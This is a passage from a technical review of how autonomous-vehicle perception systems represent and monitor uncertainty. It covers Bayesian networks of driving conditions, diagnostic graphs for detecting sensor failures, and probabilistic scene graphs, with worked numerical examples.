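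PCD therefore gives a range within which the absence of a box is informative, which a per-box score can't provide. Engineers can compare this range with the stopping distance, which was 19 metres at 25 mph in a road test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). But PCD comes from labelled test data, so the car has to recognise which tested condition it is in. The test objects stood in plain view, and the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. When an object is partly hidden, detection can also get worse as the car approaches. In another of the road tests, at 10 mph, a person partly blocked the view, and the detector's confidence started high and then dropped. PCD is the farthest distance that passes, so it can miss a failure closer to the car.

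### Misses that no reply reaches

Some misses can't be detected by any of these methods. If the network's early layers lose the pedestrian's faint outline, as an ensemble's shared encoder can, there may be no candidate box to keep, the map's cells stay near zero, and a monitor that uses those features has nothing unusual to detect. A monitor with its own network, such as DINO, can help only if that network preserves the outline.

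Objects missing from the labels are another gap. Training a map on pedestrians does not teach it to raise its probabilities for a delivery robot, and a monitor trained on recorded misses learns nothing from objects that the labellers left out. Keser and Knoll show frames from KITTI in which distant vehicles have no label, so a detector's failure to find them would not be recorded as a miss.

If a pedestrian is completely hidden by the van, any probability that someone is there has to come from earlier frames, another viewpoint or knowledge of how often people step out from such places. PCD can't supply this probability because it describes objects that the sensors could have detected.

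## Graphs of causes and graphs of failed checks

"Perceptual uncertainty graph" has no settled definition, and no paper appears to have introduced it as a technical term. Researchers link uncertainties about perception in at least three kinds of graph, whose nodes, edges and numbers have different meanings:

| Graph | Node | Edge | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence graph | A condition or an error, such as fog or a missed pedestrian | The first affects the probability of the second | Probability of an error under given conditions |
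| Diagnostic graph | A possible failure, or a test that could reveal it | The test checks for that failure | Probability that a failure is present, given the test results |
| Uncertain scene graph | An object in the scene, such as the van | A relation, such as "behind" | Probability that the object or relation is real |

The same number can therefore mean three things in the van example. In an influence graph, 0.08 could be the share of pedestrians that the lidar misses in fog. In a diagnostic graph, it could be the probability that the lidar detector is failing right now. In an uncertain scene graph, it could be the probability that the pedestrian is behind the van. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that it remains largely unclear how uncertainty about two objects' positions in a scene graph should carry over to the relation between them.

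### Bayesian networks of driving conditions

Engineers use influence graphs mainly before a car goes on the road, in the analysis that ISO 21448 requires. This international standard covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. Engineers look for performance limitations, such as missed objects, and the triggering conditions that cause them, such as occlusion. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, point out that the standard lists factors to start from but doesn't explain concretely how to model them. They propose a Bayesian network, a directed graph with no loops. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it.

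Their network for a lidar detector has seven nodes. Weather affects the state of the road and the illumination, and both of these affect reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation (when part of an object lies outside the sensor's view) affect whether the detector misses an object. With *F* for reflection, *M* for a miss and initials for the other nodes, the probability of a complete situation is

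*P*(*W*) *P*(*R* | *W*) *P*(*I* | *W*) *P*(*F* | *R*, *I*) *P*(*O*) *P*(*T*) *P*(*M* | *F*, *O*, *T*).

Experts chose the arrows in this network. Software can also learn arrows from data, but the number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Each missing arrow assumes that one variable does not directly affect another. In this network, weather can affect misses only through reflection. If fog weakens the laser pulses without changing the recorded level of reflection, the network predicts the same miss rate in fog as in clear air.

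The table entries are frequencies counted from the training data. If the data contain 200 largely occluded, untruncated objects in scenes with reflections, and the lidar misses 60 of them, the entry for a miss is 0.30. Adee and colleagues used about twenty thousand instances, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart by a research car with four roof-mounted lidars. They divided an area of 280 by 100 metres around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own tables, because detection gets worse with distance.

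This makes 140 cells, averaging about 140 instances each. If occlusion has three levels, and truncation and reflection have two each, the table for misses has 12 rows, so a typical row is estimated from about a dozen instances, and rows for rare conditions from fewer. In the map for fully visible objects, some cells had a miss rate of zero although neighboring cells had much higher rates, and the experts asked for more data there. Adee and colleagues give tunnel lighting as an example of a rare condition that may be critical for safety. Engineers could add artificial examples, but the overall probabilities would then no longer match real driving.

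Once the tables are full, engineers can use the network to find the miss rate for chosen conditions. The maps show more misses for largely occluded objects than for fully visible ones. Engineers can also work backwards to find the probability of a condition given that the lidar missed an object. Suppose 10% of objects are largely occluded, and the lidar misses 40% of these and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085, and the probability that a missed object was largely occluded is 0.04 / 0.085 ≈ 0.47.

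Adee and colleagues compare causes by this backward probability and conclude that heavy occlusion has more impact than daylight. However, the backward probability also depends on how common a condition is. If 90% of objects appear in daylight and lighting doesn't affect detection, 90% of missed objects will be in daylight too. Comparing each condition's share of missed objects with its share of all objects is more informative. In the example, heavy occlusion accounts for 10% of all objects but 47% of missed ones, while daylight accounts for 90% of both.

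The network's predictions of lidar misses were 72% to 76% accurate, depending on the evidence supplied. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of objects the lidar missed, because always predicting the more common outcome might do as well. The paper also describes the data for this check as test data in one place and training data in another. Adee and colleagues warn that consecutive recordings from the same roads can make the accuracy look too high.

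### A test for missing causes

A network drawn by experts leaves out any condition that they did not think of. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, therefore look for scenes that the network explains badly:

1. For each object in the test data, they look up the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, a detection or a miss.
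2. They calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of training objects whose outcomes had a probability at least as low.
3. They flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects have a p-value below 5%.
4. Experts examine the flagged scenes and either suggest a condition or attribute the scene to chance.
5. The researchers add the condition to the network, learn the tables again and repeat the test. If it now flags fewer scenes, the condition probably belongs in the network.

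Suppose the network gives a fully visible car a 2% chance of being missed, and the lidar misses it. If only 1% of the training objects had an outcome that improbable, the p-value is about 0.01. A scene with 20 objects should contain about one p-value below 0.05, so a scene with four such p-values is worth investigating.

In the run that flagged the most scenes for unexpected misses, the experts examined 62 of them and found no explanation for 29. For the other 33 they suggested ten conditions, most often traffic density and the dimensions of the vehicles. They also found labelling errors in eight cases, so the test evidently picks up mistakes in the data as well as causes of misses. The researchers then tested several changes to the network:

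| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or city driving affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
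| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density therefore became a parent of both occlusion and misses. The comparison of highways and cities was inconclusive because 199,645 data points came from highways and only 863 from cities. The paper does not explain how these points relate to the roughly twenty thousand instances it also reports. The experts also suggested cars loaded on trailers as a cause, but the data had no labels for them, so nobody could test this.

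The method reduces the experts' work to about 3% of the test scenes, but it finds a condition only if that condition is rarer in the training data than in the test data. If fog is equally common in both, the tables already include the extra misses it causes, so those misses look less surprising. If the car never drove in fog, there are no foggy scenes to flag. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the recordings randomly does not ensure the necessary difference in frequency. They also can't show that the final list of conditions is complete. Traffic density may itself be a proxy for some third variable.

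### Objects that might be there

A more systematic list of possible causes might leave fewer gaps. In *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, Williams (2025) proposes sorting causes by whether they originate in the self, the environment or the target (SET). In the van example, these could be the camera, the fog and the pedestrian's grey coat. A "State Tree" lists these sources, and a "Factor Tree" connects them to effects such as glare or motion blur, and then to a task such as detection. A "Perceptual Factor Model", which could be a neural network, estimates the probability that the task succeeds under given conditions. Williams reports no experiments, so it is still unclear whether engineers who use the trees overlook fewer causes.

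The target in such a model can be hypothetical. Engineers can ask how likely the car would be to detect a pedestrian beside the van if one were there, so the estimate doesn't depend on a detection. Suppose a pedestrian stands there 5% of the time, the car would detect this person with probability *d*, and false alarms are negligible. If perception reports nobody, the probability that somebody is there is

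0.05 × (1 − *d*) / (0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95).

With a *d* of 0.98 in clear air, the risk remaining after an empty report is 0.1%. With a *d* of 0.5 in fog, it is 2.6%, about 24 times as high. The fog figure is only as reliable as the data on half-hidden pedestrians in fog that engineers use to estimate *d*.

Bayesian networks can also help to choose between software designs. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) shows this with a method called MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design). The paper compares two designs that detect objects, estimate depth and label pixels from one camera. In the first, the three tasks share a base network, so a single node for epistemic uncertainty has arrows to all of them. In the second, each task has its own network and its own epistemic uncertainty node. Every node is either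 "high" or "low". The researchers estimated most of the probabilities from the Cityscapes street scenes, using Monte Carlo dropout for the epistemic part.

In the analysis of how noisy depth estimates affect planning, the separate networks did better when the probability of high depth uncertainty was below about 0.7, and the shared network did better above that. But the network for the second design treats all its sources of uncertainty as independent, although the design's three components use the same camera. Poor visibility could affect all three at once, and the calculation would not account for it.

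### When one cause affects two detectors

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, the probability that both detectors miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose fog is present 10% of the time and raises each miss rate to 8%. For each detector still to miss 1% overall, its miss rate in clear air has to be about 0.22%. If the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

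0.1 × 0.08² + 0.9 × 0.0022² ≈ 0.00064,

or 6.4 in 10,000. This is more than six times the first estimate, and 99% of the joint misses happen in fog. Separate tests of the detectors would not reveal the problem, because each still misses 1 in 100.

An influence graph with arrows from fog to both detectors gives the higher figure. If the graph has no fog node and no other link between the detectors, it gives 1 in 10,000 no matter how much data goes into its tables. Even a fog node can be too coarse. If half of the fog is dense, with a miss rate of 15%, and half is thin, with a miss rate of 1%, the average in fog is still 8%, but the rate at which both detectors miss together rises to about 11 in 10,000.

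### Tests and failure modes

An influence graph predicts errors from conditions, while a diagnostic graph infers errors from checks run as the car drives. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, list the failure modes of each module and each output, such as a camera detector missing or misplacing an object. Each failure mode is active or inactive. A test, such as a comparison between the camera's objects and the lidar's, returns "pass" or "fail", and edges connect it to the failure modes it checks. Other nodes represent prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. A test can also fail when a network's epistemic uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold.

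Failed comparisons do not show which side is wrong. In the probabilistic version of the graph, each test has a probability *d*ᵢ of detecting failure mode *i* and a probability *a*ᵢ of a false alarm about it. The "Noisy-OR" model combines them:

*P*(pass) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ) × ∏ (1 − *a*ᵢ),

where the first product runs over the active failure modes that the test checks and the second over the inactive ones.

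Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each fail 10% of the time, independently, and every *d* is 0.9 and every *a* is 0.05. The test then fails with a probability of 9.8% if both detectors work, 90.5% if one has failed and 99% if both have. After a failed test, the probability that the camera detector has failed rises from 10% to 36%, as does the probability for the lidar detector. There is a 31% chance that neither has failed. Comparisons with the radar can help separate these cases.

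The 99% is unrealistic for missed objects. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, their lists agree and the test passes, but Noisy-OR assigns a higher probability to a failed test when both are wrong. Antonante and colleagues allow other formulas, so engineers could enter a low probability of a failed test for joint misses. They would need data on joint misses to choose that probability, and such data are scarce.

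Antonante and colleagues try several algorithms for finding the active failure modes from all the test results. A deterministic one looks for the smallest set of failures that could explain the results. A probabilistic one turns the diagnostic graph into a factor graph, which multiplies the probabilities attached to all the tests and rules, and looks for the most likely combination of failures. They also train graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes and learn from labelled examples to identify active failures.

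### Which failures the tests can separate

Suppose a car compares a radar detector A, a camera detector B and a lidar detector C in pairs:

| What has failed | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | fail | fail | pass |
| B and C, in the same way | fail | fail | pass |

The results are identical, so no algorithm can separate the two cases from these tests alone. The deterministic algorithm identifies A as the failed detector because that explanation needs only one failure. If each detector fails independently 1 time in 100, that explanation is 99 times as likely as the other. The probability that only A fails is 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.0098, and the probability that only B and C fail is 0.99 × 0.01², or about 0.0001.

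In fog, with failure rates of 8% for B and C and still 1% for A, the radar, the probability that only A fails is 0.01 × 0.92² = 0.0085, and the probability that only B and C fail is 0.99 × 0.08² = 0.0063. The odds fall to about 4 to 3, and blaming A is wrong in 43% of such cases. At the van, that could mean discarding the radar's correct detection of a pedestrian because the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian.

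A diagnostic graph is *κ*-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active failures when at most *κ* are active. For pairwise tests that may pass when both sides have failed, the graph needs at least 2*κ* + 1 failure modes, and each must appear in at least *κ* tests. A third condition concerns how the tests connect larger groups. With three detectors, the tests can therefore be guaranteed to identify at most one active failure.

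The idea comes from 1960s research on processors that test one another, which *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted to perception. The paper's example of five processors in a ring, each testing only the next, shows that extra components are not enough. Five processors meet the first condition for diagnosing two failures, but each is tested by only one other. Two different sets of failures can then produce the same test results, so the ring is only 1-diagnosable.

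Diagnosability also depends on how reliable the tests are. In their later work, Antonante and colleagues calculated it for the obstacle detection in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu:

| Assumption about the tests | Failures that the graph is guaranteed to identify |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever any failure mode it checks is active | 5 |
| A test may pass if all the failure modes it checks are active | 3 |
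| A test may pass if any failure mode it checks is active | 0 |

They describe the last kind of test as the easiest to implement, and they assumed it in the experiments with their deterministic algorithm. The guarantee does not hold under this most practical assumption, so engineers have to rely on measured performance.

### Apollo in a simulator

The experiments ran Apollo in a driving simulator, with separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar and a module that fuses their results. The graph had 16 failure modes and 18 tests. Each pair of outputs had one test for missing or extra objects, one for positions that differ by at least 2.5 metres, and one for differing classes. The first test compares only the number of objects in the area that both sensors can see. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a false object elsewhere, the counts match and the test passes.

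Ten scenarios, with variations in weather and time of day, included an overturned truck, two turkeys on the road and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. They yielded 1,650 graphs, of which the researchers kept 165 for testing. Identification means giving the right verdict on each failure mode, and detection means recognising whether anything has failed at all:

| Method | Identification, all failure modes | Identification, outputs only | Identification, modules only | Detection |
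|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable side | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything the failed test checks | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

With 16 failure modes, an accuracy of 93.3% means about one wrong verdict per graph. Of the failures the factor graph reported, 85% were real, but it found only 67% of those that were present. It was less than one percentage point better than a simple rule that ranks the sensors by reliability in advance and attributes the failure to the lower-ranked one, which is a small difference with only 165 test graphs.

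The simple rules were clearly better at detection. They raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, while the factor graph may classify a failed test as a false alarm. Combining two successive graphs, with extra tests for changes over time, raised the factor graph's detection accuracy to 81.6% and its identification accuracy to 93.6%. A car that slows down in response to every failure would therefore gain little from the factor graph. The extra computation, less than a millisecond for a single graph, makes more sense if the car has to decide which output to ignore.

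In another scenario, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. The radar detects it but the camera detector does not, so their comparison fails and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The simulated collision still happens because the monitor does not brake. At 8.43 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car would need 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms.

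However, the alarm stopped for part of the approach. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but both the lidar and camera detectors missed it. Their lists agreed, so no test failed, and the monitor reported no fault until the deer was back within the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes into account that an object outside the field of view probably still exists. This would help with the deer, but not with an animal the radar had never detected.

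The method also assumes that engineers know the possible failure modes. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown" failure mode to cover any others, but a test still has to detect it. If an unforeseen condition makes all three detectors miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and every comparison between them passes.

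## Scene graphs with uncertain objects and relations

An uncertain scene graph describes the street as objects and relations, with a probability or a spread on at least some of them. It holds information the planner needs, such as where a pedestrian is and whether anyone is in the lane, in a form that people can also read. A diagnostic graph doesn't hold this information, though it can show that the camera detector has probably failed.

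### The foggy street as a graph

Perception software might build this graph of the street with the van:

| Part of the graph | Entry |
|---|---|
| Van | Exists: 0.99. Front corner 19.5 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres |
| Pedestrian | Exists: 0.7. Class: pedestrian 0.8, cyclist 0.2. Distance 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres |
| Pedestrian "in lane" | 0.16, if the pedestrian exists |
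| Pedestrian "behind" van | 0.76, if both exist |

The "in lane" figure comes from the pedestrian's estimated sideways position, which is 0.4 metres outside the lane with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. In a normal distribution with those values, 16% of the probability lies inside the lane. This assumes that the pedestrian exists, which has a probability of 0.7, so the probability that the pedestrian exists and is in the lane is 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.11. An edge probability is therefore ambiguous unless the graph specifies whether it includes the chance that the objects exist.

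"Behind" depends on two uncertain positions. Suppose it means that the pedestrian is farther from the car than the van's front corner. The estimated gap is 0.5 metres, and its variance is

*σ*² = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂,

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the two distances and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, *ρ* is 0, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres and "behind" has a probability of 0.76. If a tilted camera shifts both estimates in the same direction, *ρ* might be 0.8. The standard deviation then falls to 0.32 metres and the probability rises to 0.94. The entries for the two objects are the same in both cases, so a graph that stores only a position and a spread for each object doesn't contain enough information to choose between 0.76 and 0.94.

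### Positions weighted by evidence

Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, give the most general definition. They divide a scene graph into a discrete structure *S*, which covers the objects, their classes and their relations, and continuous values *θ*, which cover positions and sizes. Given the sensor data *Z*, a probabilistic scene graph is the distribution

*P*(*S*, *θ* | *Z*) = *π*(*S* | *Z*) × *B*(*θ* | *S*, *Z*).

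Here *π* is the probability of each possible structure, and *B* is the belief about positions and sizes if that structure is correct. For the grey shape beside the van, one structure might contain a pedestrian, another a cyclist and a third no object.

Ali and colleagues' system covers only *B*. It takes objects and classes from a segmentation of the sensor data and treats them as certain, and it makes a firm decision about which observations belong to the same object. It therefore cannot represent the pedestrian's existence probability of 0.7. The researchers describe modeling these other uncertainties as future work.

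For each object, the system stores a mean position *μ*, a covariance *Σ* that describes how far the object extends, and a count *κ* of the measured points on it. The covariance of the error in *μ* is *Σ*/*κ*, so an object with few points has an uncertain position. When a new frame shows the same object, the system merges the two estimates in proportion to their counts:

*μ* = (*κ*₁*μ*₁ + *κ*₂*μ*₂) / (*κ*₁ + *κ*₂).

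If a parked car is measured at 20 metres from 300 points and later at 21 metres from 20 points, weighting each measurement by its number of points gives a merged distance of 20.06 metres. A plain average would give 20.5 metres.

Most of the tests come from robotics and mapping. They include simulated indoor scenes, a four-legged robot that navigated to objects named in conversational commands, and lidar recordings from streets and two university campuses. On the KITTI street recordings, the system's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of objects found, was 0.91, compared with 0.67 for an earlier system that also maps objects as a graph.

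The maps got worse when Ali and colleagues stopped using the counts, which record the evidence behind each position. They replaced the weighted merge with a plain average and gave every observation the same weight in later corrections. On one campus, the average position error rose from 0.75 to 0.87 metres and precision fell from 82% to 69%, because badly merged objects left duplicates in the map. In a simulated subway station, the error rose from 0.55 to 1.21 metres.

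Accurate merged positions are no evidence that the stated standard deviations match the actual errors, because the merged positions depend only on the relative weights. If every count were ten times as large, the positions would be the same, but the stated standard deviations would shrink by a factor of about three.

Judging by the formula, the spreads are often much too small. If the points on a car-sized object have a standard deviation of one metre in some direction, the object's stated position error after 400 points is 1/√400 metres, or 5 centimetres. The average actual error on the campus was 0.75 metres, and it was still 0.37 metres when the researchers supplied the sensor's true movements. The formula would give a stated error of 0.37 metres after about seven points. It treats every point as an independent measurement, but 400 points on the near side of a parked car don't show where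 its far side is.

Two other features limit the method's use in traffic. An observation can only match an object with the same label, so if the segmentation network switches from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", the system adds a second object. The Uber software in the Tempe crash lost the pedestrian's history after similar changes of class. The merge also averages old and new positions, which is sensible for parked cars but would place a walking pedestrian somewhere along the path they have already walked.

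### Matching without an all-or-nothing decision

*PUF* (Yang, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of the uncertainties that Ali and colleagues leave out, class and matching. It takes a stream of colour images with depth measurements, uses a network to find objects and relations in each image, and adds them to a lasting 3D graph without further training. PUF keeps the full class probabilities and spreads the evidence over several possible matches, whereas earlier systems reduce each detection to its most likely class and either merge it with an existing object or reject the match.

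For each new detection and each object *k* already in the graph, it calculates a likelihood *L*ₖ by multiplying two factors. One measures how much their positions overlap, and the other how similar their class probabilities are. The probability that the detection belongs to object *k* is

*β*ₖ = *L*ₖ / (*λ* + Σ *L*ⱼ),

and the probability that it is a new object is *λ* / (*λ* + Σ *L*ⱼ). The researchers set *λ* to 0.4 after trying several values on validation data.

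Suppose the graph contains a pedestrian at the van's corner, with a likelihood of 0.5, and a cyclist nearby, with a likelihood of 0.3. A new detection then has a probability of 0.42 of being the pedestrian, 0.25 of being the cyclist and 0.33 of being someone else. If the detection's class probabilities are 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist, the pedestrian's node receives 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.25 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and 0.17 for "cyclist". The cyclist's node receives 0.15 and 0.10. PUF updates only the more likely node's position, because updating both would move the other object out of place.

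These units add up to the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the same distribution that evidential networks output. Each edge has its own Dirichlet distribution over possible relations, built from evidence in the same way.

PUF still applies some hard thresholds. It adds a new node only if the probability of a new object exceeds 0.5. In the example, there is a one-in-three chance that a second person is standing by the van, so PUF adds no node for that person from this frame. It also discards detections with scores below 0.7 before they reach the graph, so the pedestrian from the first section, with a score of 0.35, would not appear.

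To save time, PUF calculates each detection's matching probabilities separately, ignoring the rule that two detections in one frame can't be the same object. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in *β* is at most about (*N* − 1)*Mε* for *N* detections and *M* existing objects, where *ε* limits how well a second detection can fit an object that another detection already fits. They call the error negligible for typical frames with 20 detections and 30 objects. With those numbers the limit is 570*ε*, so the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 only if *ε* is below about 0.00002. The actual error may be far smaller than the limit, but *ε* is large when two people stand close together.

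The tests used indoor scenes only. On 3DSSG, a set of room scans, the main measure was the share of annotated relations for which the system found both objects and named the relation correctly. PUF reached 46.0%, compared with 27.9% for FROSS, the strongest earlier method. Without an optional prior, PUF scored 33.9%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the prior. The prior estimates a relation from how often it links objects of the same two classes in the training data, and it is given less weight if the objects are far apart. This helps because a quarter of the object pairs in the test scans appeared together in fewer than ten frames. On another indoor dataset, where PUF ran without the prior, the gain was smaller, from 22.5% to 25.3%.

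Applied to driving, such a prior might supply a probability for "pedestrian in front of van" even if the camera had never recorded the two together. This estimate could be useful, but it would reflect what is typical of streets in general rather than what is happening on the current one.

The main evidence that PUF's uncertainty tracks its errors is one example scene, in which the wrong nodes and edges have higher entropy than most of the correct ones. Repeated frames probably inflate the evidence totals. Thirty frames of a figure half hidden by a van can add almost thirty units of evidence to one node, although the van hides the same half in every frame. Schröder and colleagues avoided this in their test for parked cars by counting a group of frames as a single observation.

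### Graph networks on driving scenes

In a graph neural network, the edges let each node's estimate draw on the features of its neighbours. Heinert and colleagues use such a network to estimate the quality of a segment (a connected patch of pixels with one label) from both the segment itself and its neighbours. For example, a patch labelled "pedestrian" is less plausible in the middle of the sky than beside a van.

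In *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026) do something similar for the classes of road users. Their graph has one node for the scene in each video frame and one for each road user in that frame. Edges connect the scene to its road users and each road user to itself in the next frame. The network outputs a random set for each road user, and the gap between plausibility and belief for the predicted class is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

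On ROAD, a dataset of annotated driving videos, the random-set network can choose among 74 sets, made up of the ten single classes and 64 pairs and triples that an early version of the network tended to confuse. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network that had the same graph and internal layers. When two classes were left out of the training data, both networks were right about 75% of the time on the remaining classes, and the calibration error was 0.132 for the random-set network and 0.178 for the ordinary one. When training covered all ten classes, the ordinary network was slightly better calibrated, so the random-set network's advantage is modest and depends on the set-up.

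On nuScenes, random sets raised accuracy on familiar classes from the ordinary network's 42% to 59% and improved the log score from 7.05 to 2.08. The ordinary network must have been confidently wrong very often to score 7.05. But a network that gave all eight nuScenes classes in the test equal probability would also score 2.08 (ln 8). The 6,677 labelled road users in the test set came from only 38 graphs.

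The ROAD experiment also makes perception easier than it is in a car. The graph's nodes come from human annotations, including each road user's box, action and location, so it has no missed pedestrians or false alarms. Both networks used the same graph, so the comparison measures the benefit of random sets, not of using a scene graph.

*PRIMEDrive-CoT* starts from a detector's output instead. Mandalika, V and Nambiar (2025), in *PRIMEDrive-CoT*, calculate an uncertainty for each detected object as

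*U* = *w*₁*H*(*p*) + *w*₂|*θ*_pred − *θ*_ref|,

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the class probabilities and the second term is the difference between the object's predicted heading and a reference heading. They don't explain where a car on the road would get the reference. A Bayesian graph network, which treats the strength of connections as uncertain, then combines the objects' features and uncertainties with their distances and relative speeds. The system chooses a speed and a path and gives a short reason in words, such as a nearby pedestrian.

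The separate risk score for each object depends only on distance:

*R* = exp(−*d* / *λ*),

where *d* is the distance to the nearest lidar point on the object and *λ* sets how quickly the score falls. If *λ* is 10 metres, a parked van at 5 metres has a risk of 0.61, and a pedestrian at 20 metres who is about to step out has a risk of 0.14. The score takes no account of how uncertain either detection is.

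All tests took place in the CARLA driving simulator. The system's F1 score for braking decisions was 0.87, compared with 0.84 for an earlier system that also explains its decisions. Mandalika and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the graph network, but they didn't test a version without it. They also count lower uncertainty as an improvement. Average entropy fell from 0.60 with a basic detector to 0.42 with theirs, and a larger graph network reduced uncertainty from 0.51 to 0.43. Their detector was more accurate than the basic one, at 89% against 80%, so some of the reduction may be justified. But a detector that gave every object a class probability of 0.99 would have even lower entropy, even if many of its classifications were wrong. The researchers flag objects with an uncertainty above 0.8 and report that this threshold matched misclassified or low-confidence objects in validation,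 but they give no figures for ranking or calibration.

In *CURVE*, Liang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate the uncertainty of each relation between two detected objects by representing the relation as a vector of learned features with a mean and a standard deviation. They assume that a relation with a large standard deviation is more likely to be a coincidence of the training scenes, such as an association between danger and a certain kind of weather. The system adjusts uncertain relations using learned patterns that represent the surroundings, deletes low-confidence edges and gives the remaining uncertain ones less weight. It then predicts whether a video sequence contains a collision.

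The researchers trained CURVE on simulated scenes in clear weather and tested it on DeepAccident, another simulated dataset with different maps and varied weather:

| | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Connections per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS2G, the system that CURVE modifies | 64.8% | 36.4 | 75.9 |
| CURVE without uncertainty | 65.9% | 30.5 | 76.6 |
| CURVE | 68.1% | 35.1 | 5.8 |

CURVE scored slightly lower than RS2G on the Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to how rare collisions are and has a perfect score of 100. CURVE's main achievement is performing about as well with less than a tenth of the connections. Liang and colleagues also adapted it to DoTA, a collection of real traffic videos, where, using 5% of the labels, it matched a fully trained comparison system.

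Wrong collision predictions tended to have higher uncertainty than right ones, including on DeepAccident. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates can rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, although the researchers describe it as good calibration. Training directly rewards this ranking by penalizing wrong predictions that have low uncertainty. The evidence also concerns the final prediction for a whole sequence, not the individual edges.

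Deleting uncertain edges could be dangerous in the van scene. A relation between the car and a half-hidden pedestrian in fog would probably have a large standard deviation because the evidence for it is poor, even though the pedestrian is real and close to the lane. CURVE might then delete the most important edge in the graph. The average results don't show how often this happens.

### Do calibrated parts make a calibrated whole?

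Each of the five systems attaches uncertainty to some parts of the graph and takes other parts as given:

| System | Uncertain | Taken as given | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Position and extent | Existence, class, matching | Indoor and robot scenes, street and campus maps |
| PUF | Class, relation, matching | Existence of detections above the cut-off, camera position | Indoor scenes |
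| Woodley and colleagues | Class | Which road users exist | Annotated driving videos, nuScenes |
| PRIMEDrive-CoT | Class and heading, strength of connections | The detector's list of objects | Simulated driving |
| CURVE | Features of objects and relations | The detector's list of objects | Simulated driving, real traffic videos |

Combining methods would fill the gaps if the combined graph met four demanding conditions: every relevant object is a node, each node is calibrated, the graph models how errors depend on one another, and all of this remains true on the road. The graph would then contain the correct joint distribution for the scene, and a planner could multiply and add its numbers to get the probability of anything it needed, such as a clear path past the van.

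None of the five systems guarantees a node for every relevant object. They rely on detections, segmentations or annotations, so a pedestrian missing from those inputs has no node and no uncertainty estimate to calibrate.

Even for objects that have nodes, existence probabilities can be calibrated over a whole test set but miscalibrated for nodes with a particular relation. Suppose 100 pedestrian nodes each have an existence probability of 0.7 and 70 of them are real, so the nodes are perfectly calibrated as a group. Twenty of the 100 have a "behind vehicle" edge, and only eight of those are real, compared with 62 of the other 80. If the planner selects pedestrians behind vehicles, only 40% of the nodes it gets are real, although each has a probability of 0.7. Scene graphs make this kind of selection easy, since finding objects by their relations is one of their main uses. Engineers would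 have to check calibration separately for the relations that matter to the planner.

Dependence between errors can change the answer even if every node is calibrated in every group. Suppose the path past the van crosses 20 cells of a map, and each cell is free with a probability of 0.99. If the cells are independent, the whole path is clear with a probability of

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the cells are always either all free or all occupied, the probability is 0.99. Other patterns give other values:

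| Pattern of occupied cells | Probability of a clear path |
|---|---|
| Never more than one at a time | 0.80 |
| Independent | 0.82 |
| Four independent blocks of five | 0.96 |
| All 20 together | 0.99 |

The blocks of five are the most realistic of these patterns, because a pedestrian covers about five cells in the map that Kängsepp and Kull tested. A planner that requires a probability of 0.95 would brake in the first two cases and drive on in the others. Testing the cells one by one can't show which case applies, because each cell is free 99% of the time in all of them.

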